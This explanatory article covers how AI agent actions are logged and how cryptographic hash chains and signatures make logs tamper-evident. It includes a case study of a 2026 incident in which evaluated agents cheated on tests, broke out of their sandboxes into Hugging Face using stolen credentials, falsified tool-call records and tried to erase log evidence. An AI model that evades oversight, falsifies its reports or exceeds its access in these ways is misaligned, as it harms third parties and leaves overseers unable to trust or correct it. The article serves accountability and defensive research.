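# Audit logs of AI agent actions when the agent, the host or the operator cannot be trusted

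## How agent actions are logged and what cryptography adds

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, such as a command shell, a database client or a web browser. An audit log is an ordered record of what a system did and when, which people can consult if they disagree about what happened. An agent's log would list its tool calls, their results and the permissions that allowed those calls.

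The organisation that deploys the agent, its operator, normally runs the software that writes the log and also keeps the file, often on a machine that the agent's own tools can reach. If that machine is compromised or the operator is dishonest, the evidence comes from the party under suspicion. Cryptographers worked on this problem before AI agents existed. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes an untrusted logger and examines how outsiders can still detect changes to its records.

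### One action and the parties that could record it

Suppose an online shop tells an agent to tidy up its database, and the agent deletes the table of orders. Similar accidents have happened. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) describes a deletion that took nine seconds. A person is unlikely to step in that quickly, and the investigation depends on whatever records remain.

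*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that most agents run. The software around the model, here called the harness, sends the model a list of messages containing the instructions and history. The harness runs any tool call in the reply, appends the result to the list and sends the list again. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or the harness reaches a step limit.

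So the deletion begins as text in the model's reply, which contains a request to run `DROP TABLE orders`. This database command removes the table and everything in it, but it has not run yet. If the model runs on an outside provider's servers, the provider can record the prompt and the reply but cannot directly observe whether the command ran. The provider receives the result only in the next prompt, in whatever form the harness reports it.

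The harness then checks the request against its permission rules, may ask a person for approval, and passes the command on. It handles more of the information about an action than any other component: the user's request, the reasons the model gave, the exact command, the permission decision and the result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, calls this sort of recording "integrated instrumentation". The alternative is "boundary interception", where a recorder sits at a tool, gateway or system boundary and needs no access to the agent's internals.

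The host, meaning the machine and its system software, is one such boundary. To run the command, the host starts a process and opens a connection to the database. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, can record the process, the files it opens and the network address it contacts. This record would not normally show why the agent issued the command to delete the table. If the connection is encrypted, a recorder on the network cannot read the command.

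Pirch and colleagues used kernel monitoring in their experiments, partly because an agent's later actions might undo the effects they wanted to observe. A monitor attached to one process can miss its child processes, and agents that work inside containers (isolated software environments) start processes under a different parent, so the researchers had to add filters for both cases.

The last source is the database service, whose log can record the command, the account that sent it, the time and whether the deletion succeeded. This makes it the best place to confirm that the table is gone. But the log identifies only the account, so if the agent connected with a developer's credentials, the entry shows the developer's name and may not show that an AI was involved. The service is also an independent source only when someone other than the operator runs it. In that case it is a counterparty,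 meaning an outside person or service on which an agent acts. An operator that hosts its own database has no counterparty here and holds every record of the deletion except the model provider's.

### What ordinary agent logs look like

In practice, most agents write a simple log file in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. An entry for the deletion might look like this:

`{"time": "10:02:17", "tool": "shell", "command": "DROP TABLE orders", "result": "ok"}`

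Anyone with permission to write to the file can change the command to something harmless or remove the line, and the file will still look orderly. Pirch and colleagues note that malicious tools or skills (third-party extensions for agents) can overwrite such logs. Operating systems have long had protections against this. A Linux administrator can mark a file as append-only, so that programs can add lines but not change old ones, or restrict who may write to the log directory.

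The researchers looked for equivalent protection in four popular open-source agents. They found none in OpenClaw, IronClaw or Nanobot, and partial protection in NemoClaw. They then tested whether an attacker who could only send messages to the agent could gain the ability to change its log files. The attack succeeded on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, where success meant working in at least one of up to three trials.

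Nanobot resisted the attacks even though it had no log protection, possibly because the researchers ran it with its optional sandbox switched on. When they repeated their full set of attacks on IronClaw with two other language models, most still worked, which suggests that the weakness is in the software around the model.

The study covered only four agents and deliberately excluded coding agents, on the grounds that their environments are more tightly controlled. That may overstate how controlled they are. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) reports that coding agents by 2026 ran with the developer's full privileges. An agent's commands can then edit any log file that the developer can edit, unless some other safeguard prevents it.

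*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker who takes over an agent could therefore erase the evidence of the takeover. It also reports that a centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems. Sending each entry to a separate server would largely achieve this, but it would give little protection against a dishonest operator, whose administrators also control that server.

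### Debugging data and audit logs

Much of what people call agent logging is meant to help developers find out why a task failed, how long each step took and what it cost. For these purposes, they can keep only a sample of the runs, shorten long outputs and delete everything after a few weeks. Pirch and colleagues class agents' log files as "ephemeral state", along with task queues and stored tool outputs, because the agent can do without them once a loop has finished.

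An audit log has to be useful to someone who did not observe the agent's run and may not trust the operator. Under the standard in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions and decisions during and after a run. The paper calls for developers to capture inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. It makes deployers responsible for protecting the log and making tampering evident.

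*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives an example of a fuller log entry for a single tool call. The entry links the call to its session, the agent's plan at the time, the specific permission the agent used and the version of the policy that allowed the call. If an agent deleted a database table, an investigator could use such entries to check which permission allowed the deletion and whether the plan had changed just beforehand.

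Wang and colleagues warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. More detail doesn't make a log more trustworthy, because an operator can falsify a detailed entry as easily as a brief one, and detecting the falsification requires cryptography.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. NIST expects the hash functions it approves to be one-way, which means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance. It also expects them to be collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Anyone who holds the hash of a document can therefore check later whether a copy matches the original.

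To protect privacy, the scheme in *Clawed and Dangerous* stores hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the text. Investigators can't recover the text from a hash, so they need to get it from another source. If they already suspect a particular command, such as `DROP TABLE orders`, they can hash it and check whether the result matches the log.

Anyone can compute a hash, so a person who alters an entry can also replace its hash. A message authentication code (MAC) addresses this with a secret key. The writer computes a short tag from the message and the key, and a checker with the same key recomputes the tag to see whether it matches. NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* describes it as a way to detect both accidental and intentional changes. But everyone who can check a tag can also make one. If the shop and its auditor share a key, a valid tag cannot prove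 to a judge which of them wrote the entry.

A digital signature uses two keys. The signer keeps a private key for making signatures and publishes a second key that anybody can use to check them. IEEE's overview *Message authentication* calls the extra property this provides non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed. A signature still shows only that somebody used the private key. If the key is stored on a compromised host, the intruder can sign as the operator. A signature can also be valid when the entry it covers is false.

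All of this depends on the cryptography being secure. Crosby and Wallach state that their design assumes attackers cannot forge signatures or find hash collisions. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Those standards look like the safer choice for signing audit logs, because a log may be needed as evidence years after the event.

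### A hash chain with three entries

Each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the entry before it, so the chain can reveal a missing or moved entry, which hashing each entry separately would not. The table below shows a chain for the shop's agent, first as written and then after two kinds of tampering. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64.

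| Entry | Original log | Only entry 2 altered | Entries 2 and 3 rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Previous: none. "List tables." Hash: 5b1e | Unchanged. Hash: 5b1e | Unchanged. Hash: 5b1e |
| 2 | Previous: 5b1e. "Delete orders." Hash: c94a | Previous: 5b1e. "Read orders." Hash: 81d3 | Previous: 5b1e. "Read orders." Hash: 81d3 |
| 3 | Previous: c94a. "Report finished." Hash: 27f0 | Previous: c94a. "Report finished." Hash: 27f0 | Previous: 81d3. "Report finished." Hash: e6a2 |

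To check the log, an auditor hashes each entry and compares the result with the value stored in the next one. If somebody has altered only entry 2, the first comparison passes because entry 1 hashes to 5b1e and entry 2 contains 5b1e. The second comparison fails because entry 2 now hashes to 81d3, while entry 3 still contains c94a. The auditor learns that something changed at that link, but not what the original entry was.

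Entry 3 is more exposed. No later entry contains its hash, so somebody could alter it, or cut it off, without breaking any link.

In the last column, the tampering party has also replaced the value stored in entry 3. Every comparison now passes, so the log is a valid hash chain even though it describes events that never took place. Doing this to a million entries is hardly more difficult, since hashing is fast and needs no secret.

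MACs or signatures on log entries prevent an outsider who lacks the key from altering them undetected, but an operator who holds the key can change an entry and authenticate the new version. Some schemes replace the key at intervals and destroy the old one, which protects entries written before an intruder arrives. However, an operator who was dishonest from the start could have kept a copy of the old key.

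The one trace of the rewriting is the final hash, which has changed from 27f0 to e6a2. An auditor who received 27f0 before the rewriting can recompute the chain, get e6a2 and know that the log has changed. To avoid detection, the operator would need two different histories with the same final hash, which collision resistance rules out.

The timing of the auditor's copy matters, because 5b1e, the hash taken after the first entry, would not expose the change to the second. If the operator signed the hash when handing it over, the auditor can also prove to others that 27f0 came from the operator. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the parties who submit events immediately pass the logger's signed commitments to auditors, so that those parties cannot later help the logger rewrite history.

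To confirm that a later hash in a plain hash chain extends an earlier one, an auditor has to process every entry in between. Arranging the hashes in a tree greatly reduces this work.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

None of this stops the operator from editing or deleting the file. Crosby and Wallach consider a tamper-proof log, which nobody could alter, impractical for digital records held by a dishonest logger. They aim instead for a tamper-evident log, which lets people detect alterations afterwards. They note in their conference slides that commercial "write only" storage devices offer a stronger guarantee, but only if the device works correctly. To keep the records available, somebody also needs to hold extra copies.

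Detecting tampering also depends on someone checking the log, however good the cryptography. Crosby and Wallach add that a logger can change an entry without detection if it can predict that the entry won't be audited. In the case of the shop's deleted table, an auditor would need to have obtained a hash after the agent ran the command but before anyone rewrote the log, and would then need to check the later log against that hash.

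## What accountability requires when a party may be dishonest

Rewriting a log is only one way to mislead an auditor. The other ways depend on whether the dishonest party is the agent, whoever controls the host, or the operator.

### What each party could do to the record

The agent usually has the least control over the log, because the harness writes it. But an agent whose tools can reach the log file can edit, delete or reorder entries. It can also mislead an auditor without changing the log. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) mentions agents that take a step through a less closely logged part of a system, or that present a false record of their actions. Investigators found attempts of this kind in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, in which agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform during a security evaluation.

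An agent that cannot tamper with its log can still give a false account of its work. In the coding experiments in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents could not tamper with their logs, but 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. If an operator copies such a report into a tamper-evident log, the log preserves the false claim.

An intruder or rogue administrator who controls the host has much more power, because the harness and the logger run on that machine and the signing key is often stored there too. They can alter stored entries, stop the logger temporarily, or feed it false results to sign. They cannot alter or delete copies that have already left the machine, or the records of outside services.

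The operator can do all of this and also controls what outsiders see. It can give its insurer one version of the log and a customer another, or refuse to release anything. It decides what the harness records, so an embarrassing action may never get an entry.

An operator can commission an audit that only looks independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that checks invoices against purchase orders. In one version, the agent certifies its own work. In another, an internal audit team has a second agent repeat the checks, using the same family of models and the provider's own logs. The paper gives both versions the lowest grade for independence. A false entry in the provider's logs could get past both agents.

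How far a log can be trusted also depends on when the dishonesty began. If an intruder took over the host at noon, an honest logger wrote the entries before noon and they are worth protecting, but later entries deserve little trust. Investigators first have to establish when the break-in happened, which the intruder has a reason to hide.

If an operator is dishonest from the first entry, the log has no honest portion to protect. The operator can write and sign a false entry, and every later check of the signature and the hash chain will pass. Giving an outsider an early hash still has some value, because the operator then can't change its account after learning what other people's records show. But those other records are needed to prove that the account was false.

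### Seven requirements for the log

The table below separates the requirements an auditor might have for a log. The examples return to the shop whose agent deleted its table of orders. Each example meets the requirement in its own row but fails the one in the next row, and the last fails the first requirement, integrity.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example that fails the next requirement |
|---|---|---|
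| Integrity | Nobody has changed or removed an entry since the logger wrote it. | Every entry is intact, but somebody has moved a late approval ahead of the deletion. |
| Order | Entries appear in the sequence in which the logger wrote them. | The sequence is right, but the shop keeps two logs and shows its insurer the one without the deletion. |
| A single history | Everyone who consults the log sees the same entries. | Everyone sees the same log, but the harness never recorded the deletion. |
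| Completeness | Every action that should have an entry has one. | The deletion has an entry, but the entry gives the result as "failed". |
| Truth | Entries match what happened. | The entry reports the deletion correctly, but names an account that the agent shares with two developers. |
| Attribution | The log identifies who or what was responsible for each action. | The log names the agent and the employee who approved the deletion, but the shop refuses to release it. |
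| Availability | People entitled to consult the log can obtain it when they need it. | The shop releases the log at once, after editing an entry. |

Cryptography helps most with integrity, order and a single history, because auditors can test these by comparing hashes and signatures. Completeness and truth are harder to test because they depend on events outside the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof of this for completeness. Suppose an agent breaks a rule and the operator leaves the action out of the log. The operator's signed entries, and any hashes of them that outsiders hold, are then the same as if the agent had obeyed. An auditor with only this material cannot tell the two situations apart, and so cannot certify that the agent followed the rules.

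Proving a violation is easier. According to the same paper, it can take just one authenticated action and a complete record of the agent's permissions.

### How two published standards compare

The auditability principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus covers several of these requirements. The Consensus reports that regulators in different countries are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. These criteria cover integrity and completeness. The principle also refers to verification by authorised parties, which implies some form of availability. Attribution falls mostly under a separate principle on traceable identity.

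However, the principle doesn't require that everyone see the same version of the log, and it leaves deployers to protect it. That is sensible if the threat is an outside attacker or the agent itself, but if the deployer is the suspect, it gives the suspect control of the evidence. The Consensus also describes ledgers that let users see what an agent did for them, but these draw on the operator's internal log.

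*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives one dimension of auditability from each part of the verdict an audit has to deliver: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted.

- Action recoverability asks whether the log has enough detail to reconstruct each action. A log that records a database call but omits the query fails.
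- Lifecycle coverage asks whether the log shows the surrounding steps. An auditor may see that an agent sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier draft and a person had then approved a revised one.
- Policy checkability asks whether the log contains the fields needed to apply a rule. If a tool requires prior approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.
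- Responsibility attribution asks whether the log shows the whole chain of delegation. It fails if an entry names the agent that made a call but not the agent that assigned the task.
- Evidence integrity asks how well the record is protected, on a scale from 0 (no protection) through append-only and hash-chained to 3 (signed).

Policy checkability is a useful addition to the seven requirements, since a log can accurately record everything it was designed to record and still lack the field an auditor needs. The framework is weaker on dishonest operators. An operator that holds the signing key can sign a rewritten log, or two conflicting ones, and still reach level 3, which Nian and colleagues describe as allowing outsiders to verify a record without relying on the original system.

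They also argue that five dimensions are enough, because every other candidate either reduces to one of them or, like privacy, is a design constraint. The requirement for a single history seems to be a counterexample. Availability is part of their definition of auditability, which requires a system to preserve and expose its evidence, but it is not a separate dimension. On completeness, they acknowledge that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

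### Proof of guilt and protection from false accusations

People who suspect the operator need the log, but an honest operator may need it too. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks in which different organisations run the computers and may not trust one another. Its first guarantee, called completeness, is that any fault affecting an honest participant eventually leads to proof against a faulty participant or to lasting suspicion of one. (Completeness here refers to detecting faults, not to whether a log records every action.) Its second guarantee, called accuracy, is that no honest participant ever faces valid proof of misconduct or remains under suspicion permanently.

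Each participant keeps a hash chain of the messages it sends and receives. When it sends a message, it attaches a signed hash of its newest entry, which commits it to the whole log up to that point. The receiver records the message and returns a signed hash from its own log. An entry for an incoming message must include the sender's signed hash, so no participant can invent an incoming message.

Other participants then check the log. They collect the signed hashes, ask for the corresponding entries and confirm that everything belongs to one chain. They also rerun the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software and compare the outputs with those in the log.

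Suppose a storage server with 10 units of space promises 8 to one client and 5 to another. Each promise looks proper to the client that receives it, and the server might try to hide the conflict by keeping a separate log for each client. If it did, the signed hashes collected from the two clients would not fit into one chain, which would prove that the server cheated. If it kept a single log, rerunning the requests would show that it had promised more space than it had.

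When a participant fails to answer, the others mark it as "suspected", because the network may be slow, and withdraw the mark once it responds. They mark a participant as "exposed" only when they have proof that anyone can check.

Suppose an outside company hosts the shop's database, loses the orders table through its own mistake and blames the shop's agent. With an ordinary log, the shop can show that its agent only read the table, but the hosting company can reply that the shop edited the log. Under PeerReview, the hosting company would have to produce a deletion request with the shop's signature, which it does not have. The shop could also release its log, and the hashes the hosting company received with earlier messages would show that the shop had not rewritten the entries they cover. An honest operator therefore has good reason to want a log that it cannot secretly alter, because otherwise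 its records are little use in its defence.

PeerReview treats a hacked participant as faulty, just like a dishonest one, so it would not clear a shop if an intruder had signed the deletion request with the shop's key. It also requires that each participant, or at least one of those who check it, be honest. It cannot detect faults whose effects no honest participant observes, or false information from outside the system, such as a weather station's report of a gale when there is only a light breeze.

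Rerunning the inputs proves misconduct only if the software is deterministic, that is, if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. The language models behind AI agents often give different replies to the same prompt, so a mismatch would not prove misconduct, though the signed messages and hash chains would still work.

PeerReview also detects only breaches of a specified protocol. If the shop's rules allowed the agent to delete tables, PeerReview could not expose the deletion of the orders as a fault, however bad the decision was.

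### Why audits deter only if the evidence survives

Haeberlen and colleagues note that accountability alone is not enough where a fault does irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a file. They do suggest that the prospect of exposure may deter some faults. Gans and Holden, who are economists, examine when that works for AI agents that can hide what they have done. Their central argument runs roughly as follows:

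1. An agent chooses the action that serves its objective best, taking possible penalties into account.
2. Audits deter a violation only if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. The expected penalty is the chance of an audit, multiplied by the chance that the audit finds evidence and by the size of the penalty.
3. An agent can reduce the chance that an audit finds evidence by concealing the violation, at some cost to itself.
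4. If the agent can erase all the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, the expected penalty is zero and the violation still pays. Neither more audits nor harsher penalties can change this.

In the model, the provider writes the agent's objective, sets the penalties and commits to a random schedule of audits. The agent understands the odds correctly. To deter a violation, the chance of an audit must be at least (g − c) / (d × S), where g is what the agent gains from the violation, c is what the agent loses by concealing the violation, d is the chance that an audit still finds evidence after concealment, and S is the penalty.

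Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. If the agent cannot conceal anything and an audit always finds the evidence, auditing 1% of runs is enough. If the agent can spend 2 on concealment to cut d, the chance that an audit finds the evidence, to 10%, the required rate rises to 8%. As d approaches zero, the required rate passes 100%. A larger penalty only lowers the value of d at which this happens.

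Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model, because a provider can make the penalties in an agent's objective very large. This works only if the evidence survives concealment, the agent cannot learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. They conclude that in the July 2026 intrusion, the evidence of the main violation survived but the other two conditions failed.

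Stronger auditing deters some agents, but it also gives those that still break the rules more reason to hide their violations. As audits become more frequent, the share of violators that auditors catch can therefore fall, and the harm that a remaining violator does to third parties can rise. An operator that detects fewer violations can't assume that its agents are behaving better.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models a population of agents, similarly concludes that a more credible check on how agents obtained their answers gives them a stronger incentive to tamper with the evidence. It finds that raising the agents' perceived risk of detection avoids this problem. One way to do that is to plant decoy data that raises an alarm when an agent uses it.

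Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* that Gans and Holden's result is a theoretical prediction, not a measured failure rate. The first premise is probably the most doubtful. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into an agent's objective does not necessarily change how the agent ranks its actions. They also note that an agent may give up nothing by concealing its actions if it uses the provider's resources to do so, which would make the problem worse.

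When evidence is easy to erase, it may help to make concealment harder or reduce the gain from violations. For example, a provider could give an agent credit for stopping when it has no authorised way to complete a task. If stopping earns no credit, and an unauthorised attempt has no downside except the possible loss of the reward, the agent does at least as well by making the attempt as by stopping.

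Gans and Holden say that the same mechanisms apply to people, although nobody can write a person's objective and a person's wealth limits the penalty. These limits make it even more important that evidence survives when the suspect is the operator. An operator with the only copy of its log can easily erase the evidence, so the threat of an audit may do little to deter it unless losing the log carries a heavy penalty.

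## What the records of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion showed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. Some tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They began leaving messages for one another on a shared server that supplied software packages, and they used the same server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its production servers and copy private data and code. About 1,200 agents used the shared server to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the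 attack.

The last two figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining its records. Their report and OpenAI’s own technical report were both published on 26 August. Hugging Face had published a reconstruction at the end of July.

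### Four records and their holders

OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, which contain their tool calls, the results and the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. It also held the message board, which it copied on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face had logs from its own platform.

The remaining logs came from a sandbox that the agents had taken over and used as a base. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, had rented the sandbox. Hugging Face retrieved some of these logs while it was shutting the intruders out. It recovered about 17,600 actions from them and matched the actions with its platform logs, according to the summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

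| Record | Holder | Contents | What the agents could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | OpenAI | About 1,300 agent runs | Investigators found no successful edits to stored entries up to 13 July |
| Message board | OpenAI | More than 70,000 messages and files | Agents had administrator access to the server before OpenAI copied the board |
| Platform logs | Hugging Face | Activity on its dataset servers and programming interface | Agents had full control of at least one production server |
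| Sandbox logs | A Modal customer, then Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July | Agents had full control of the sandbox |

The sandbox logs would be weak evidence on their own, because they were on a machine that the agents controlled. Matching them with the platform logs made them much more useful, because the agents would have had to falsify both sets consistently to mislead Hugging Face.

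A log of commands can show which files an agent took, but it rarely shows why the agent wanted them. Hugging Face, which had mainly the commands to go on, concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their tests. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning, and they concluded that the main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to trick it. They had an AI model classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The model classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. These percentages are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely.

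### Testing completeness with a second record

The investigators could partly test whether the transcripts were complete, because a message normally appeared both on the board and in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. If a message was on the board but not in any transcript, they knew that a transcript was missing or incomplete.

The investigators first tried this on about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a sample of board messages, 15 were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. Nobody could have discovered from the transcripts alone that most of the attack was missing.

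OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. Some were already in the earlier set. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from those sent between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file transfers, and had an AI model search every transcript for the action that wrote each one. The model found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the agent, or a script the agent had written, but not the action, and it could not trace the remaining message.

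Most of the missing actions were lost when a transcript broke off before the agent sent the message or when a reset of the agent's container erased a stretch of activity. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it had seen messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. If 93 of the 100 sampled messages are traceable, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

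These percentages describe only activity on the message board. Agents also communicated through other parts of the package server and exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the copied board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on that server. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they knew but did not check it carefully.

The larger weakness is that both records came from OpenAI. Comparing them can reveal an action missing from one, but not an action missing from both.

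### Working out the order of events

The transcripts included an approximate start and end time for each run, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore had to estimate them to find out which of 1,200 agents did something first.

They looked for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example by running the `date` command, and estimated the times of the actions between those moments. Often an agent saw the time only because it had internet access it was not supposed to have.

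To test the method, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, and the worst was about nine hours out. The tests came disproportionately from parts of the transcripts with many known times. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions.

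The timestamps are accurate enough for a timeline of the attack, but not always for determining which agent did something first. For example, at least three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent that popularized the practice on the board. Wijk and colleagues say that errors in their timestamps could explain this apparent order.

### False entries and rewritten entries

Agents had falsified tool-call records in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the cases the investigators found were small tests. These records failed the truth requirement but not the integrity requirement, because they were already false when OpenAI's systems stored them.

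The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but expecting one gave the agents a reason to hide what they had done, as the prospect of an audit does for violators in Gans and Holden's model.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, though Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer checking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

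Some agents also tried to remove evidence already in the record. They edited log files inside their own sandboxes, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI produced by a separate mechanism. The investigators found no successful change to earlier transcript entries up to 13 July, so keeping the log out of the agents' reach seems to have worked until then. Agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems between 13 and 19 July, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents altered transcripts during that time.

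The message board was more exposed to tampering. OpenAI's timeline shows agents gaining administrator access to the server on 13 July and again on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. For up to a week, agents may have been able to delete or rewrite messages about the attack. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to do this in the transcripts, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, partly because the agents had little reason to, but they could not rule it out. They had no transcripts from the 19 July break-in, so they could not check what agents did with the access they gained that day.

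A hash of the board taken on 12 July and kept by someone outside OpenAI would have removed much of this doubt about the messages sent before then.

### How the two companies connected their incidents

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out but not whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events and says the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

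On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity involving the package server led OpenAI to start its own investigation. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account with an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two while dealing with its break-in. The programmer Simon Willison, who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk about the incident, notes that this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

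The matching credentials showed only that the incidents might be connected, since two different attackers could have obtained the same ones. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. These matches were much stronger evidence, because each company had collected its evidence before knowing what the other had found. They were also lucky, since they came from ordinary files and logs rather than from a signed receipt that one company had given the other.

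These matches identified the operator but not the individual agents. To identify the agents, the investigators needed the transcripts, because agents chose their own names on the board and could post under anyone else's. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed only that the message came from whoever had first claimed the name with that key, and one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators were unsure at first whether each name belonged to a single agent, but they became more confident once they could trace almost any message to a transcript.

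OpenAI had relevant evidence well before 19 July. According to its report, an alert on 27 June led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

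### What OpenAI controlled

Almost everything the METR and Redwood investigators examined came through OpenAI. The company limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose those dates because an agent first gained administrator access to the package server on the first, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. This excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation.

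The investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not search its systems. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no independent copies for comparison. They also could not question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the report paraphrases others. The report states that, apart from this and any redactions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

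The two reports also describe the 6 July switch to a new package server differently. OpenAI told the investigators that the switch erased the messages on the earlier board. OpenAI's own report says that it took the old server offline and preserved its storage. Both accounts can be true if the new server started empty and OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. If so, messages from the first part of the agreed period may still exist. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

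Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. The report also omits code snippets and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI had shown in its talk, whereas Hugging Face's reconstruction includes code and evidence from its systems. Wijk and colleagues published many of the agents' messages but only summarised the instructions.

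Other critics have questioned whether investigators can be independent if their future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They say they knew a harsh experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

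They also depended on OpenAI to read the evidence. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless description. They found no instance of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this problem by accident, because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, on its own machines.

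The investigators describe OpenAI as very forthcoming and call the exercise an excellent precedent. They had planned a single two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided about 200 others and the full set of board messages, and it later invited them back twice. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

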